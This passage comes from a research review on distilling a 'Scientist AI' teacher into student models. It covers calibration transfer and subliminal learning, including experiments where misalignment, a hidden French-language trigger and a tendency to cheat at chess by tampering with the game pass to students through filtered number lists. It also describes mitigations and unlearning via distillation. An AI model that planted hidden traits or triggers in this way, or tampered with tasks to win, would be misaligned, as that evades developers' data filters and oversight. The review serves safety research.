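| 70-billion-parameter model, from five sampled answers | 0.194 |

The student beat a uniform guess, but by only about 46% of the teacher's margin. It was also overconfident. The order it rated most likely was right on 52% of turns, but its average confidence was 73%. A Brier score depends on how informative the answers are as well as how calibrated they are, so an overconfident student can still score better than a uniform guess.

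The model trained on the true orders picked the right order on 45% of turns, far above the one in six expected by chance, but its probabilities scored worse than a uniform guess. Training on the teacher's posterior therefore produced better estimates of uncertainty than training on the correct answers.

The teacher is only partly Bayesian, because the language model weighs the whole conversation at once. When Cui and Lin had it rate each new message separately and combined the ratings by Bayes' rule, the best score was 0.176. The ratings did not work as true likelihoods, even though the resulting posterior had the right form.

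### Beliefs that do not guide actions

The teacher's posterior determines its action. Cui and Lin tested whether this link survived distillation by examining 181 turns on which the student had to make a decision. The student's action agreed with the plan implied by its stated probabilities on only 76 of them (42%). In one conversation, it correctly ranked the other person's priorities as water, firewood and food, then rejected a deal that both the human negotiator and the teacher's planning method would have accepted.

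They then replaced the student's stated probabilities before it wrote the rest of its answer. Giving it complete certainty in the true order changed its action or offer on 1.5% of turns, compared with 1.8% for a false order. Of the changes made after it was given the true order, five moved the student closer to the human's choice and eleven moved it further away. A student trained without the probabilities was slightly better than the full student at predicting human decisions to accept or reject.

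The student had evidently learned the report and the action as two mostly separate skills. Similarly, a student trained on the Predictor's slow mode to write both the chain of statements and the final number could learn to produce them separately. An inspector might then find nothing wrong with the chain and still know little about how the student arrived at the number.

### A student that asks its own questions

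Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained students on three puzzles for which they could compute the posterior exactly or nearly so:

- In Circuit Decoding, the player can reveal 18 of the 24 output bits of three hidden logic circuits and has to deduce the rest.
- In Movie Recommendation, the player asks a simulated user to compare ten pairs of films, then recommends one of 40 others.
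- In Word Guess, the player looks for one of 40 five-letter words and learns after each guess how its letters match the secret word.

The teacher is a conventional program that updates its posterior after each answer. It asks the question with the highest expected information gain, meaning the one whose answer should reveal most about which hypothesis is true. The student is an 8-billion-parameter language model that learned to write down the teacher's posterior before each action.

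| | Before distillation | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits fully decoded | 0% | 92.7% | 100% |
| Best film recommended | 3.2% | 34.5% | 41.0% |
| Average number of word guesses | 32.0 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

Writing out the belief mattered when the decision required further calculation. Students that copied only the teacher's actions recommended the best film 8.5% of the time and needed 19 guesses to find a word. They often asked good enough questions but could not work out what followed from the answers. In Circuit Decoding, where the revealed bits are part of the answer, students did almost as well without the written belief.

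The student's beliefs were mostly accurate. In Circuit Decoding, its final probabilities differed from the exact posterior by an average of half a percentage point per bit, though by then the revealed bits had usually determined the remaining ones. In Word Guess, it correctly judged which words remained possible on more than 99% of turns. Unlike the negotiator, this student also acted on what it wrote. In 98% of cases, it recommended the film to which it had given the highest written score.

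The student copied the choice of questions less consistently. In Circuit Decoding, the teacher asked a question with the highest possible information gain 96% of the time, and the student did so 97% of the time. In Word Guess, the teacher always asked such a question, while the student did so 61% of the time. This did little harm, because many of the student's other guesses were almost as informative.

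### Mistakes that the teacher never had to repair

In nine of 400 Word Guess episodes, the student never found the word. In seven of them, it had dropped the secret word from its list on the second or third turn because of a wrong judgment or a copying error. It then repeated one wrong guess until it had used all 40 attempts. The teacher never keeps a wrong list, so the student had seen no examples of repairing one. In the 15 test episodes where students dropped the secret word, the word returned to the list only once.

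These nine episodes account for more than a quarter of the student's guesses. In the other episodes the student averaged 2.5 guesses, close to the teacher's 2.3. A student can therefore lose a hypothesis even when its teacher's posterior is exact. The written list contained no sign that it might be wrong.

Such failures can also cluster. A student trained on randomly chosen guesses had none in the main test. On another 400 episodes it failed nine times, each time with the same list of 40 words, so a test without that list would have shown no failures.

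Li and colleagues also compared teachers with different posteriors. In Movie Recommendation, a more accurate posterior raised the student's success from 34.5% to 40.9%. In Circuit Decoding, replacing a very good approximation with exact inference lowered the student's success from 92.7% to 84.0%, although both teachers solved every puzzle. The exact teacher may have chosen less predictably among equally good questions, which would make it harder for the student to imitate, but the experiment does not establish this. Developers of a Scientist AI could face a similar problem if they choose a teacher by its accuracy alone.

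Most comparisons used a single training run, and chance can affect the results a lot. Two students trained on the same data with the same random seed differed only because of small variations in the processor's arithmetic. When they copied actions alone, one failed to find the word in 155 episodes and the other in 98. With written beliefs, they failed in nine and six.

### Students that could match their teachers but do not

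*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton et al., 2021) distinguishes a student's fidelity to its teacher from its accuracy on new data. With ordinary teachers, students often gave very different predictions from their teachers even when they had the capacity to match them perfectly. In those cases, the mismatch must come from the training or the transfer set.

The students were sometimes more accurate because they did not match the teacher exactly. When the researchers added artificially generated images to a transfer set of photographs, fidelity to the teacher rose but accuracy on real test images fell. A company that selects students by test accuracy could therefore prefer one that copies the teacher less closely. That may be harmless for image search, but it is a problem when the teacher's probabilities are the reason for building the system.

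In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), students with the same architecture as their teachers also never reached complete agreement with them, though on small datasets the students that agreed more gained more from distillation. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that distillation brings a student's reasoning closer to the teacher's than ordinary fine-tuning does, but the correlation between this closeness and the student's performance was weak and not statistically significant.

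The measure of fidelity also matters. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* counts how often teacher and student have the same top answer. A teacher that puts the risk of harm at 10% and a student that puts it at 0.1% agree on "no harm", but a guardrail with a 5% limit would block the action under the teacher's estimate and allow it under the student's. For longer answers, *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) compares complete responses instead of single next words. If a student agrees with its teacher on 99% of words, and the disagreements are independent, about 13% of 200-word answers will be identical.

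### When calibration passes to the student

Standard distillation can pass on accuracy without calibration, as *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) warns. For example, a student can rank the possible answers in the same order as its teacher but assign them the wrong probabilities.

*Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) shows how a teacher's overconfidence can be passed on to the student. On multiple-choice questions, the study compared a language model's usual output with that of a probe, a small network that predicts the answer from the model's internal activity.

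| Source of the answers | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Language model's output | 74.5% | 44.7% |
| Student of that output | 48% | 26.6% |
| Probe | 52% | 50.3% |
| Student of the probe | 35.5% | 29.4% |

The first student's confidence was about 1.8 times its accuracy, close to the teacher's ratio of 1.7. The probe's student was much better calibrated but still slightly overconfident. Evidently, the language model's internal activity contained better information about its uncertainty than its output did. But comparing average confidence with average accuracy is only a weak test of calibration, because overconfident and underconfident answers can cancel out.

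A student can be less overconfident than its teacher. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) trained students using mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their targets. Students of well-calibrated teachers were generally well calibrated too. An accurate but overconfident teacher had a student that was about as accurate and better calibrated. The study attributes the improvement to mixup, so the result is evidence about that training method more than about distillation in general.

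A calibrated teacher may also make its students more accurate. *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compares teachers' calibration errors with their students' accuracy and concludes that calibration is an important part of being a good teacher. That result is about how well students choose answers, so it leaves open whether their probabilities are right.

### Which errors students copy

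Distillation can pass on a teacher's mistakes more readily than its correct answers. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that students' agreement with their teachers increased most on the teachers' incorrect predictions. The effect was stronger for teachers with a higher loss. Higher temperatures usually weakened the effect but did not always remove it.

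A likely reason is that these students also learn from correct labels. The labels already supply the answers the teacher gets right, so the teacher adds little there, but only the teacher pushes the student towards the answers it gets wrong. The study does not present the effect as unavoidable and recommends checking a teacher's typical errors before distilling it for safety-critical use.

*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) mathematically analyses a much simpler case, linear regression. The student fully inherits the teacher's error in the patterns the student learns, but only a small part of the teacher's error in patterns the student hasn't learned. More unlabelled questions reduce only the student's error in copying the teacher, so better training can make the student reproduce the teacher's mistakes more closely.

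On-policy distillation behaves differently because the student learns from its own answers. *ErrOPD* (2026) tested this with a reverse KL loss and found a sharp threshold. Students that already made an error in 0.11% of their answers rose to at least half the teacher's error rate within 42 training steps, while students that started at 0.05% did not pick it up. With a different student model, the threshold was between 0.09% and 0.33%.

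A rare error can cross this threshold when it is part of a common decision. In one experiment, the student often continued lists past their proper end. The teacher did not, but it tended to stop too early. Training the student to copy this teacher corrected the overlong lists but also taught it to stop too early. A teacher that did not stop too early corrected the overlong lists just as completely and passed on no new error.

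The same threshold could also block useful behaviour. If a student almost never mentions a toxic by-product, on-policy training gives it few chances to learn from a teacher that does. Training on the teacher's own explanations avoids this problem but exposes the student to all of the teacher's errors.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

A small loss on familiar questions is weak evidence of how a student will treat unfamiliar ones. Vadera and colleagues tested their networks on kinds of images that were not in the training data, such as letters for a network trained on digits. They measured the chance that a network would be more uncertain about a randomly chosen unfamiliar image than about a familiar one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

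| Network and foreign images | Loss on familiar images, teacher → student | Detection of foreign images, teacher → student |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network for digits, shown letters | 0.362 → 0.408 | 0.944 → 0.670 |
| Convolutional network for digits, shown letters | 0.269 → 0.296 | 0.888 → 0.882 |
| Convolutional network for photographs, shown other photographs | 0.799 → 0.859 | 0.729 → 0.762 |

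All three students did slightly worse on familiar images. The first also lost most of its ability to recognize letters as unfamiliar, while the second kept that ability and the third improved slightly. Calibration has no clear meaning in this test, because a letter has no correct digit. The test instead measures whether the teacher's caution carries over to inputs outside the transfer set, which depended heavily on the type of network.

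Choosing the right transfer set is the most direct way to preserve that caution. In an experiment with points in a plane, Korattikara and colleagues drew the student's questions from the whole area, including places far from the data. For digits, they only added slight noise to the training images, because nobody can cover all possible images. A Scientist AI's teacher could label any question its developers can write, but the developers would still have to include unfamiliar questions.

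Skills can generalize even more narrowly than probabilities. Li and colleagues trained students on two of their three puzzles and tested them on the third, where none did noticeably better than the original language model. In Circuit Decoding, the original model asked questions that revealed enough to identify the circuits in 46% of episodes, compared with only 5% for the distilled student. Cui and Lin had more success with a second negotiation task that closely resembled the first. Without further training, their method scored 0.134 on a differently scaled Brier score, where a uniform guess scores 0.167.

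An agent can also create its own unfamiliar questions, since each action affects the situation it faces next. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) call this problem the calibration-transfer gap in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. Suppose an estimator has learned from the teacher's work that a certain kind of half-finished task succeeds 90% of the time. If the student succeeds from the same point only 60% of the time, the estimator will overestimate its chance of success by 30 percentage points. The student may also reach situations that the teacher never enters, like the word list without the secret word.

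Training on the student's own attempts could reduce the gap, but Lin and colleagues found no test of this in their survey of 120 core papers on uncertainty in language models and agents. None of the papers measured whether estimates of an agent's final success stayed calibrated when a distilled student did the work. A few related studies distilled calibrated beliefs for individual turns. This evidence is most relevant to the agentic version of the Scientist AI.

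## Experiments on traits that pass from teacher to student through unrelated data

A student can acquire traits of its teacher that have no visible connection to the answers it copies. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Their paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, appeared in *Nature* in 2026. If developers wrongly believe that a Scientist AI's teacher has no goals, a harmless-looking set of questions and probabilities might pass the goals they missed to the student.

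### Numbers from a teacher that loves owls

In the basic experiment, the teacher and the student start as copies of the same language model. The researchers give the teacher a trait, either by training it further or with a system prompt, a standing instruction such as "You love owls." The teacher then continues lists of random three-digit numbers, and a filter discards every answer that contains anything else. The student trains on the remaining lists without seeing the system prompt. The researchers then ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 wordings. A control student trains the same way on numbers from a copy of the model without the trait.

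Cloud and colleagues found that students of a teacher that preferred owls came to prefer them too. Traits also passed through computer code and written reasoning. Some teachers were misaligned, meaning they tended towards harmful behaviour, and their students could become misaligned as well. But the preference for owls did not pass from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a student built on Alibaba's Qwen.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, September 2026) repeated the animal experiment with Qwen and Google's Gemma, and added Mistral's Ministral. Each teacher wrote 30,000 lists, and the researchers kept 10,000 for training. They confirmed the general finding on Qwen, with slightly larger effects for eagles, pandas and phoenixes than in the original experiment.

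The effect was larger for politicians than for animals. When the teacher was prompted to favour Donald Trump, its Qwen student named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for a control student. Chess moves also transmitted preferences, though generally less strongly than numbers.

Other results limit the original claim. The effect was smaller in Gemma than in Qwen, and almost absent in Ministral for every trait and task. On Qwen, students of teachers that favored elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than control students did. After the animal-preference training, only about half of Qwen's answers named a single animal as requested, compared with 99% before. Van der Weijden and colleagues did not repeat the experiments with misaligned teachers, and they could not repeat the original's main experiments because OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning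 service those experiments required.

### The theorem on shared starting weights

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why the shared starting point matters. Suppose the teacher has taken one small training step that strengthens a trait. If a student with the same starting weights takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, that step cannot weaken the trait, apart from effects that are negligible when the steps are tiny.

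The proof is short for squared error. Let g be the gradient of the trait loss, which is low when the trait is strong. The teacher's weights move by Δ = −η_T g, where η_T is its learning rate. Let J be the matrix that describes how the copied outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. To reduce that difference, the student moves its weights by η_S JᵀJΔ, where η_S is its own learning rate. The trait loss changes by

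g · (η_S JᵀJΔ) = −η_S η_T |Jg|²

A square cannot be negative, so the trait loss falls or stays the same. It stays the same only if the teacher's change does not affect the outputs the student copies. The proof does not depend on what those outputs are about.

For example, suppose a network has two weights, u and v, both starting at zero. The numbers it writes depend on u, and its preference for owls is u + v. Training moves the teacher to u = v = 0.1, which gives it a preference of 0.2. A student that copies only the numbers moves u to 0.1 and leaves v at zero, so its preference is 0.1, half the teacher's. In a differently built student, the preference might be v − u, and copying the same numbers would give it a slight aversion to owls.

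*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) makes a similar point about language models. It treats the teacher as essentially a random network that turns preferences into small shifts in its outputs. Those shifts map back to the same preference only in a student with the same internal structure.

The theorem covers only one small step, while real training takes thousands. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) studied many steps of training in a small network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three extra outputs that had no meaning. The teacher learned to recognize digits. The student started with the same weights and learned to match only the teacher's three extra outputs, using only images of random noise. It still recognized 55% of real digits on average over 100 runs, compared with 10% for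 guessing.

At most training steps, the direction that improved the match with the teacher also slightly improved digit recognition. It was almost perpendicular to the direction for improving digit recognition, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but the small overlap added up. When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlap at every step, digit recognition fell to 10%. The student still matched the extra outputs as well as before, so the training loss could not be used to tell whether the hidden skill had passed on.

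*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) extends the mathematics for this kind of network. It shows that the number of extra outputs limits how much of the teacher's skill can pass to the student, and that random noise transmits more than real images do because noise activates more of the network. Its experiments also confirm that the student needs the teacher's starting weights.

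### A vector that the student learns

Language models are more complicated than digit classifiers, and a trait such as a love of owls seems unrelated to numbers. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (June 2026), Blank, Bhatia and colleagues proposed an explanation for how such traits pass through numbers. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations, the values it computes while processing text, to change its behaviour. Blank and colleagues argue that a system prompt acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector.

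They measured both vectors as average differences in activations:

v_teacher = average with the trait prompt − average with a neutral prompt

v_student = average after training − average before training

As training went on, the student's shift aligned more closely with the teacher's vector. For control students, the cosine similarity stayed at about 0.1.

To test whether the vectors cause the effect, the researchers removed the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote numbers, but left its system prompt in place. Students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the trait. Adding the vector to a teacher without the system prompt transmitted the trait. In a trained student, undoing the change along the student's own vector removed more than half of the effect.

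The account also predicts which traits will pass on. For 16 animals on Qwen, the strength of the preference researchers could induce by adding the vector correlated at 0.75 with the strength of the preference students acquired. Preferences for the four animals on which the vector had no effect did not transfer at all. Random vectors also passed to students but produced no recognizable trait.

According to Blank and colleagues, some of a vector's effects depend on its meaning, and others are specific to one model. Filtering removes the effects that depend on meaning from the data, but a copy of the same model can still learn the vector from the model-specific ones. In their tests, adding a model's own vector made its number lists easier to predict, whereas adding a vector from another model, OLMo, made Qwen's lists harder to predict.

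The paper does not claim that a single vector explains everything. Its main tests used prompted teachers, whereas a Scientist AI's unwanted tendency would come from training. An appendix reports a test with a teacher trained to have a preference, and one vector explains most of the effect there too.

### Skills, triggers and cheating

A preference for owls is a simple trait that a one-line prompt can produce. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested more complicated ones in October:

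| Trait | Data the student trained on | Comparison | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the outputs of a small random network (share of variance explained) | Word lists and answers to ordinary requests | 0.27 for a linear formula | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Counting letters correctly | Answers to ordinary requests | 27.3% before training | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| Answering in French if the prompt contains a woman's name | Number lists | 0% for men's names or no name | 23.5% | 95.5% |
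| Trying to cheat at computer chess | Number lists | 10.9% before training | 58.3% | Nearly 100% |

The chess result is the most relevant to a student's goals. The model plays against a chess program that it can beat only by tampering with the game. Students of an unaltered teacher, or of teachers steered with random vectors, tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games, so training on ordinary number lists did not cause the cheating. The French result shows that a student can learn a rule that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears.

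A single steering vector does not fully account for these skills. For the random network, the best vector that Dubiński and colleagues could find matched the student on familiar inputs, with a score of 0.39. On inputs halfway between the whole numbers used in training, it scored 0.11, compared with 0.29 for the student.

Transfer was much stronger when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for 32 possible next words or numbers at each step (soft targets). Students that saw only the teacher's chosen words learned nothing useful about the random network apart from the answer format. The French trigger passed through chosen numbers alone, but this took 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000, and the final effect was weaker. Soft targets make it easier to copy a teacher's calibrated probabilities, but they may also make it easier to copy unintended traits.

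All the students fell well short of their teachers. The researchers present the results as proof that such transfer is possible and don't claim to know how common it is.

### Training settings

Results differ on when subliminal learning occurs, largely because it depends on training details. Most experiments with open models use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The rank of this addition is the number of independent directions in which it can change each weight matrix.

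Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that transfer was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer with full training, or with plain gradient descent, which doesn't adjust step sizes automatically as Adam and other common adaptive methods do. But George Morgulis and John Hewitt (2026) found in *Subliminal Steering* that biases did pass to the student without LoRA or adaptive methods when they steered the teacher with a vector.

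*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) explains much of the disagreement. The researchers trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher prompted to love cats. A student with full fine-tuning named cats as its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student trained with a rank-1 addition to its weights. The peak at intermediate ranks disappeared when the researchers chose a suitable learning rate for each rank.

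Full training also transmitted the preference strongly when it used 500,000 different lists. Plain gradient descent worked too, given enough different examples. Repeating a small set of examples was much less effective, even over 40 passes. The paper suggests that large datasets favour simple changes that fit all the examples, such as a general preference for cats, over memorizing each list.

These results make it less likely that subliminal learning occurs only in small experiments. A Scientist AI's student can train on practically unlimited fresh answers, which help keep it calibrated but could also strengthen the transfer of hidden traits.

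Whether a student shows an inherited trait can also depend on its system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained one student to prefer wolves while its system prompt described it as ChatGPT. It named wolves 97.9% of the time with the same system prompt but only 13.0% of the time without one, close to the original model's 8.9%. A test without the system prompt would have missed almost all of the preference.

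### Students built on different models

If transfer requires shared starting weights, developers can avoid it by building the student on a different model from the teacher's. The letter-counting experiment supports this. Dubiński and colleagues trained Nvidia's Nemotron on the Qwen teacher's answers, and it counted 9.5% of examples correctly, compared with 9.3% for its control. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training raised its score to 80.9%.

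*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless reported transfer between models from different companies. The teachers favoured a country, a religion or a political leader while answering ordinary requests, and the researchers removed answers that revealed the preference. Students from several model families still acquired the preference. Across three additional models and two targets, students named the favoured target in 6% to 96% of answers, compared with 0% for control students.

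Open-ended requests, such as asking for a story, transmitted the preference much better than requests with only a few reasonable answers. Transfer also depended more on the proportion of affected examples in the training data than on their number. Several filters failed to stop the transfer, including one that used a language model given a full description of the method. Rewriting every answer with another model did not reliably stop it either.

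Later work suggests that the data were more closely related to the trait than they seemed. Feng and colleagues cite follow-up studies in which people and language models could often identify the preference from subtle traces in the text. For example, a party checklist that never mentions Britain is still recognizably British if it includes "bin liners". A student can learn from such clues without the teacher's weights, but Feng and colleagues found only weak transfer between models in their own tests.

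Changing the starting weights should therefore block most of the transfer that relies on a shared internal structure, but not transfer through the meaning of the training data. For a Scientist AI, this could be a reason to train on bare probabilities rather than written explanations, because explanations leave more room for subtle clues. The drawback is that bare probabilities provide no chain of reasoning to inspect.

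### Attempts to prevent or detect transfer

A developer who has to start from the teacher's base model can try to prevent transfer during training. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, keep the student's outputs close to those of the base model early on and then gradually relax the constraint. They call this liminal training. Its loss is

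ordinary training loss + λ(t) × KL(base model ‖ student)

The weight λ stays at 1 for the first third of training and then falls steadily to zero. The researchers tested the method on five models, using number lists and written solutions to school mathematics problems. The table shows average changes from the base model in percentage points:

| Training | Animal preference, number lists | Animal preference, mathematics solutions | Mathematics score |
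|---|---|---|---|
| Data from a neutral teacher | +0.03 | −0.17 | +25.2 |
| Data from a biased teacher | +3.0 | +3.32 | +23.0 |
| Same biased data, liminal training | +0.2 | +0.85 | +22.2 |

In the mathematics experiment, liminal training removed about three quarters of the average effect and kept nearly all of the improvement in mathematics. But Gemma's animal preference still rose by 4.1 points, and Llama lost about seven points of its gain in mathematics. Paraphrasing the data and freezing some of the network's layers were less reliable. Applying the constraint late in training worked worse than applying it early, probably because the student had already acquired the trait.

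In the digit experiment, however, liminal training reduced the student's hidden skill only from 55% to 49%. Kitkana and Arora found that it slowed the transfer, which then sped up as the constraint weakened. Removing the overlap between the two gradients worked far better, but this requires developers to know which trait to block.

Feng and colleagues found that some other constraints made transfer stronger. Penalizing large weight changes caused students with high-rank additions to acquire a preference that they otherwise barely showed. Liminal training constrains outputs instead of weights, which may explain the difference. But transfer also grew stronger when they trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and increased the penalty for outputs that differ from the original model's. Developers therefore can't assume that a constraint reduces transfer in their own setting without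 testing it. Liminal training would also do little for a student with random starting weights, because it has no useful base model to stay close to.

Another approach is to look for the trait in the data. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) search for the system prompt that makes a teacher's answers most probable. In theory, with unlimited unfiltered data, the teacher's actual prompt fits best. On number lists from four animal-loving teachers, their method produced a prompt naming the correct animal in 18 of 20 runs. By comparison, in van der Weijden and colleagues' reproduction, a simple statistical classifier could barely distinguish a panda-loving teacher's lists from control lists.

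The search sometimes recovered the trait from data that had not affected a student. Changes to the training method could then cause students to acquire the trait from that data. So data that leaves one student with no sign of a trait may still transmit it to the next. The search works best when the trait can be described briefly, which may not be possible for a bias that arose in training.

### What this means for a goal-free teacher

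These experiments show that a teacher's trait can pass to the student, but not that the absence of a trait also passes on, or that copying a goal-free teacher erases goals the student already has. The control students do not test either claim, because their teachers had the same ordinary tendencies as the students.

The two-weight network shows why erasure can fail. Suppose the teacher has u = v = 0 and no preference for owls, while the student starts with u = 0 and v = 0.3. Both output the same numbers, so the loss is zero and the student keeps its preference. If the student had started at u = v = 0.1, training it to copy the teacher's numbers would have returned u to zero and halved the preference. The theorem therefore allows a teacher to weaken a trait in a student whose weights are close to its own. The weights of a language model trained on human text would not be close to those of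 a Predictor trained from random weights.

A teacher that only seems goal-free might have a slight tendency to give reassuring answers. For this tendency to pass to the student through harmless probabilities in the way the theorem describes, it would have to affect those probabilities at least slightly. The student would also have to start with the teacher's starting weights or weights close to them, and the training would have to use enough different questions, with settings that favour transfer.

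The 2025 design does not obviously meet the second condition, because its world model and inference machine are separate networks with different tasks. The 2026 design could meet it if developers later distilled the Predictor into a student with the same architecture. Running the same code with the same random seed could give both networks identical starting weights, so developers should change the seed. There is also a risk if they update a Predictor, find it too slow, and train a copy of the earlier version on its answers. This resembles the experiments, where the teacher is a slightly altered version of the student's starting model.

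The theorem is less informative about a Predictor that has trained for a long time from random weights. In Zhang and Chen (2026), *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, transfer grew as the teacher moved away from the shared starting point, then weakened once the teacher had moved too far. At that distance, the student can match the teacher's outputs by changing its weights in other ways.

Researchers have tested several kinds of numerical output, but number lists and meaningless outputs are only partly comparable to calibrated probabilities. Shorter numbers do not seem to protect against transfer. In van der Weijden and colleagues' tests on Qwen, preferences passed more strongly through one- and two-digit numbers than through three-digit ones. A percentage such as 60% is also a two-digit number, but the teacher has more freedom in choosing ten arbitrary numbers than in answering one question that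 has a correct answer.

Zhang and Chen's second experiment is closer to the case of a question-answering student. A small network learned to recognize both handwritten digits and clothing. The teacher then learned to confuse trousers with sandals, while the student started from the original network and copied only the teacher's outputs for digits. When the networks had four hidden units, the student confused trousers with sandals at about 41% of the teacher's rate. Wider networks passed on less of the confusion, and convolutional networks, a common design for images, passed on almost none. Only a simulated quantum network passed on nearly all of it.

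For ordinary networks, then, useful answers to one set of questions may reveal little about a bias that affects answers to another set. That is moderately reassuring for a Predictor, but the networks were tiny, and each student saw only 5,000 digit images. A Predictor would answer many kinds of questions, including some related to the bias. Including unusual questions in the transfer set helps preserve the teacher's caution, but it might also expose more of the bias, much as random noise exposed more of the digit teacher's skill.

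Calibration tests would probably miss a small bias. If the teacher answers 60.1% where 60% is correct, it would take about a million known outcomes, even with independent questions, for the error to reach twice the statistical uncertainty. But a student that learns from the teacher's stated probabilities receives the extra 0.1 percentage points in every example, without the noise of real outcomes. If the student generalizes this bias into a tendency to reassure, its errors on dangerous questions will be correlated.

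## Experiments on what the student brings from its own starting weights

A student that starts as a pretrained language model may already have tendencies that its teacher lacks. In experiments on small language models, pretrained students had an unwanted ability that their teacher lacked. Copying the teacher made them stop showing the ability but didn't remove it, and a little retraining brought it back. A student that started from random weights and copied the same teacher had no hidden ability for retraining to bring back. These experiments tested skills, so they are only indirect evidence about goals.

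### Copying a teacher that never learned Korean

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) studied how to make a trained model lose a particular ability. They first trained a language model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English and a billion of Korean. They then trained a second model of the same design on the English alone and used it as the teacher.

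Two students then learned to match the teacher's probabilities on both English and Korean text. One started as a copy of the bilingual model, and the other from random weights. After a full pass through the bilingual model's original training text, both students matched the teacher almost perfectly, so comparing their outputs in either language would have shown almost no difference between them.

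The researchers next trained both students and the teacher on Korean documents for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens, which is less than 1% of the Korean the bilingual model was trained on. They tried ten learning rates and recorded the best result at each point, as a determined attacker would. The student that had previously learned Korean recovered it much faster than the teacher learned it, while the student that started from random weights was about as slow as the teacher. The pattern was the same in 300-million-parameter models, where the teacher had learned to add and subtract but not to multiply or divide.

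A pretrained student of the Scientist AI's Predictor would be like the bilingual copy. The student would have learned drives from human text that its teacher lacks, and it could match the teacher's answers while keeping much of what produces those drives.

### How an ability can survive without showing

Suppose a network's Korean output is a × g, where a is the strength of the skill and g controls how much of it reaches the output. The bilingual model starts with a = 2 and g = 1, and the teacher's output is 0. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the other, so g, the smaller weight, falls faster. If the steps are small, a has fallen only to 1.73 when g reaches 0. Training then stops because the loss is zero, and 87% of the skill remains.

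A random student might start with a = g = 0.01. Its output is already close to zero, and training on the teacher's answers never builds the skill. Suppose someone then retrains both students towards an output of 2, using half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1. The formerly bilingual student reaches 0.6 after one step, because only g has to change. The random student takes 25 steps to reach the same output.

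Real networks have no single weight that switches Korean on and off, but the example shows why we cannot tell from a training loss whether a skill is missing or blocked.

A blocked tendency could matter even if no attacker retrains the student. A company that retrains its guardrail every month might undo the block by accident. The transfer set might also fail to block the tendency everywhere. Lee and colleagues could include plenty of Korean text because they knew they wanted to suppress Korean, but developers who want to suppress self-preservation do not know every question that would bring it out.

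### Distilling into random weights

Developers rarely have a teacher that never learned the unwanted ability. Lee and colleagues therefore suppressed the ability in the original model and distilled the result into a network with random weights. They tried three standard suppression methods. The best one for arithmetic was to train the model to spread its probability evenly over all possible answers to multiplication and division problems. Accuracy on those problems fell from 87% to about 1%, while accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 88% to 80%.

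The suppressed model quickly relearned to multiply and divide, but its student relearned much more slowly. In some experiments, the student was nearly as resistant as a model trained from scratch without the unwanted material. The student's resistance depended on how well the ability had been suppressed in the teacher. Another method left the teacher with 6.8% accuracy on the unwanted problems and only 62% on the others, and that teacher's student resisted retraining less.

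A student that starts from random weights can therefore lack some of its teacher's unwanted traits. This is consistent with subliminal learning, in which a hidden trait passes most easily when teacher and student share starting weights. It only applies to traits that the teacher's answers do not reveal, since a student with random weights still copies the errors in those answers.

### Erasing part of the weights

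Training from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tested a compromise called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). It damages a copy of the suppressed model and then repairs it by distillation from the undamaged version. The student's starting weights are

θ_student = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + α β N

N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the old weights to erase. With α = 0.6, for example, every weight shrinks to 40% of its former value before the noise is added. With α = β = 1, the student starts from entirely random weights.

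More damage made the unwanted ability return more slowly, but the repair required more computation. Setting α to 0.2 helped noticeably with Korean, whereas arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At its strongest, the method produced a model that resisted retraining as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It did so with 60–80% of the computation and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data. The amount of shrinking mattered much more than the amount of noise.

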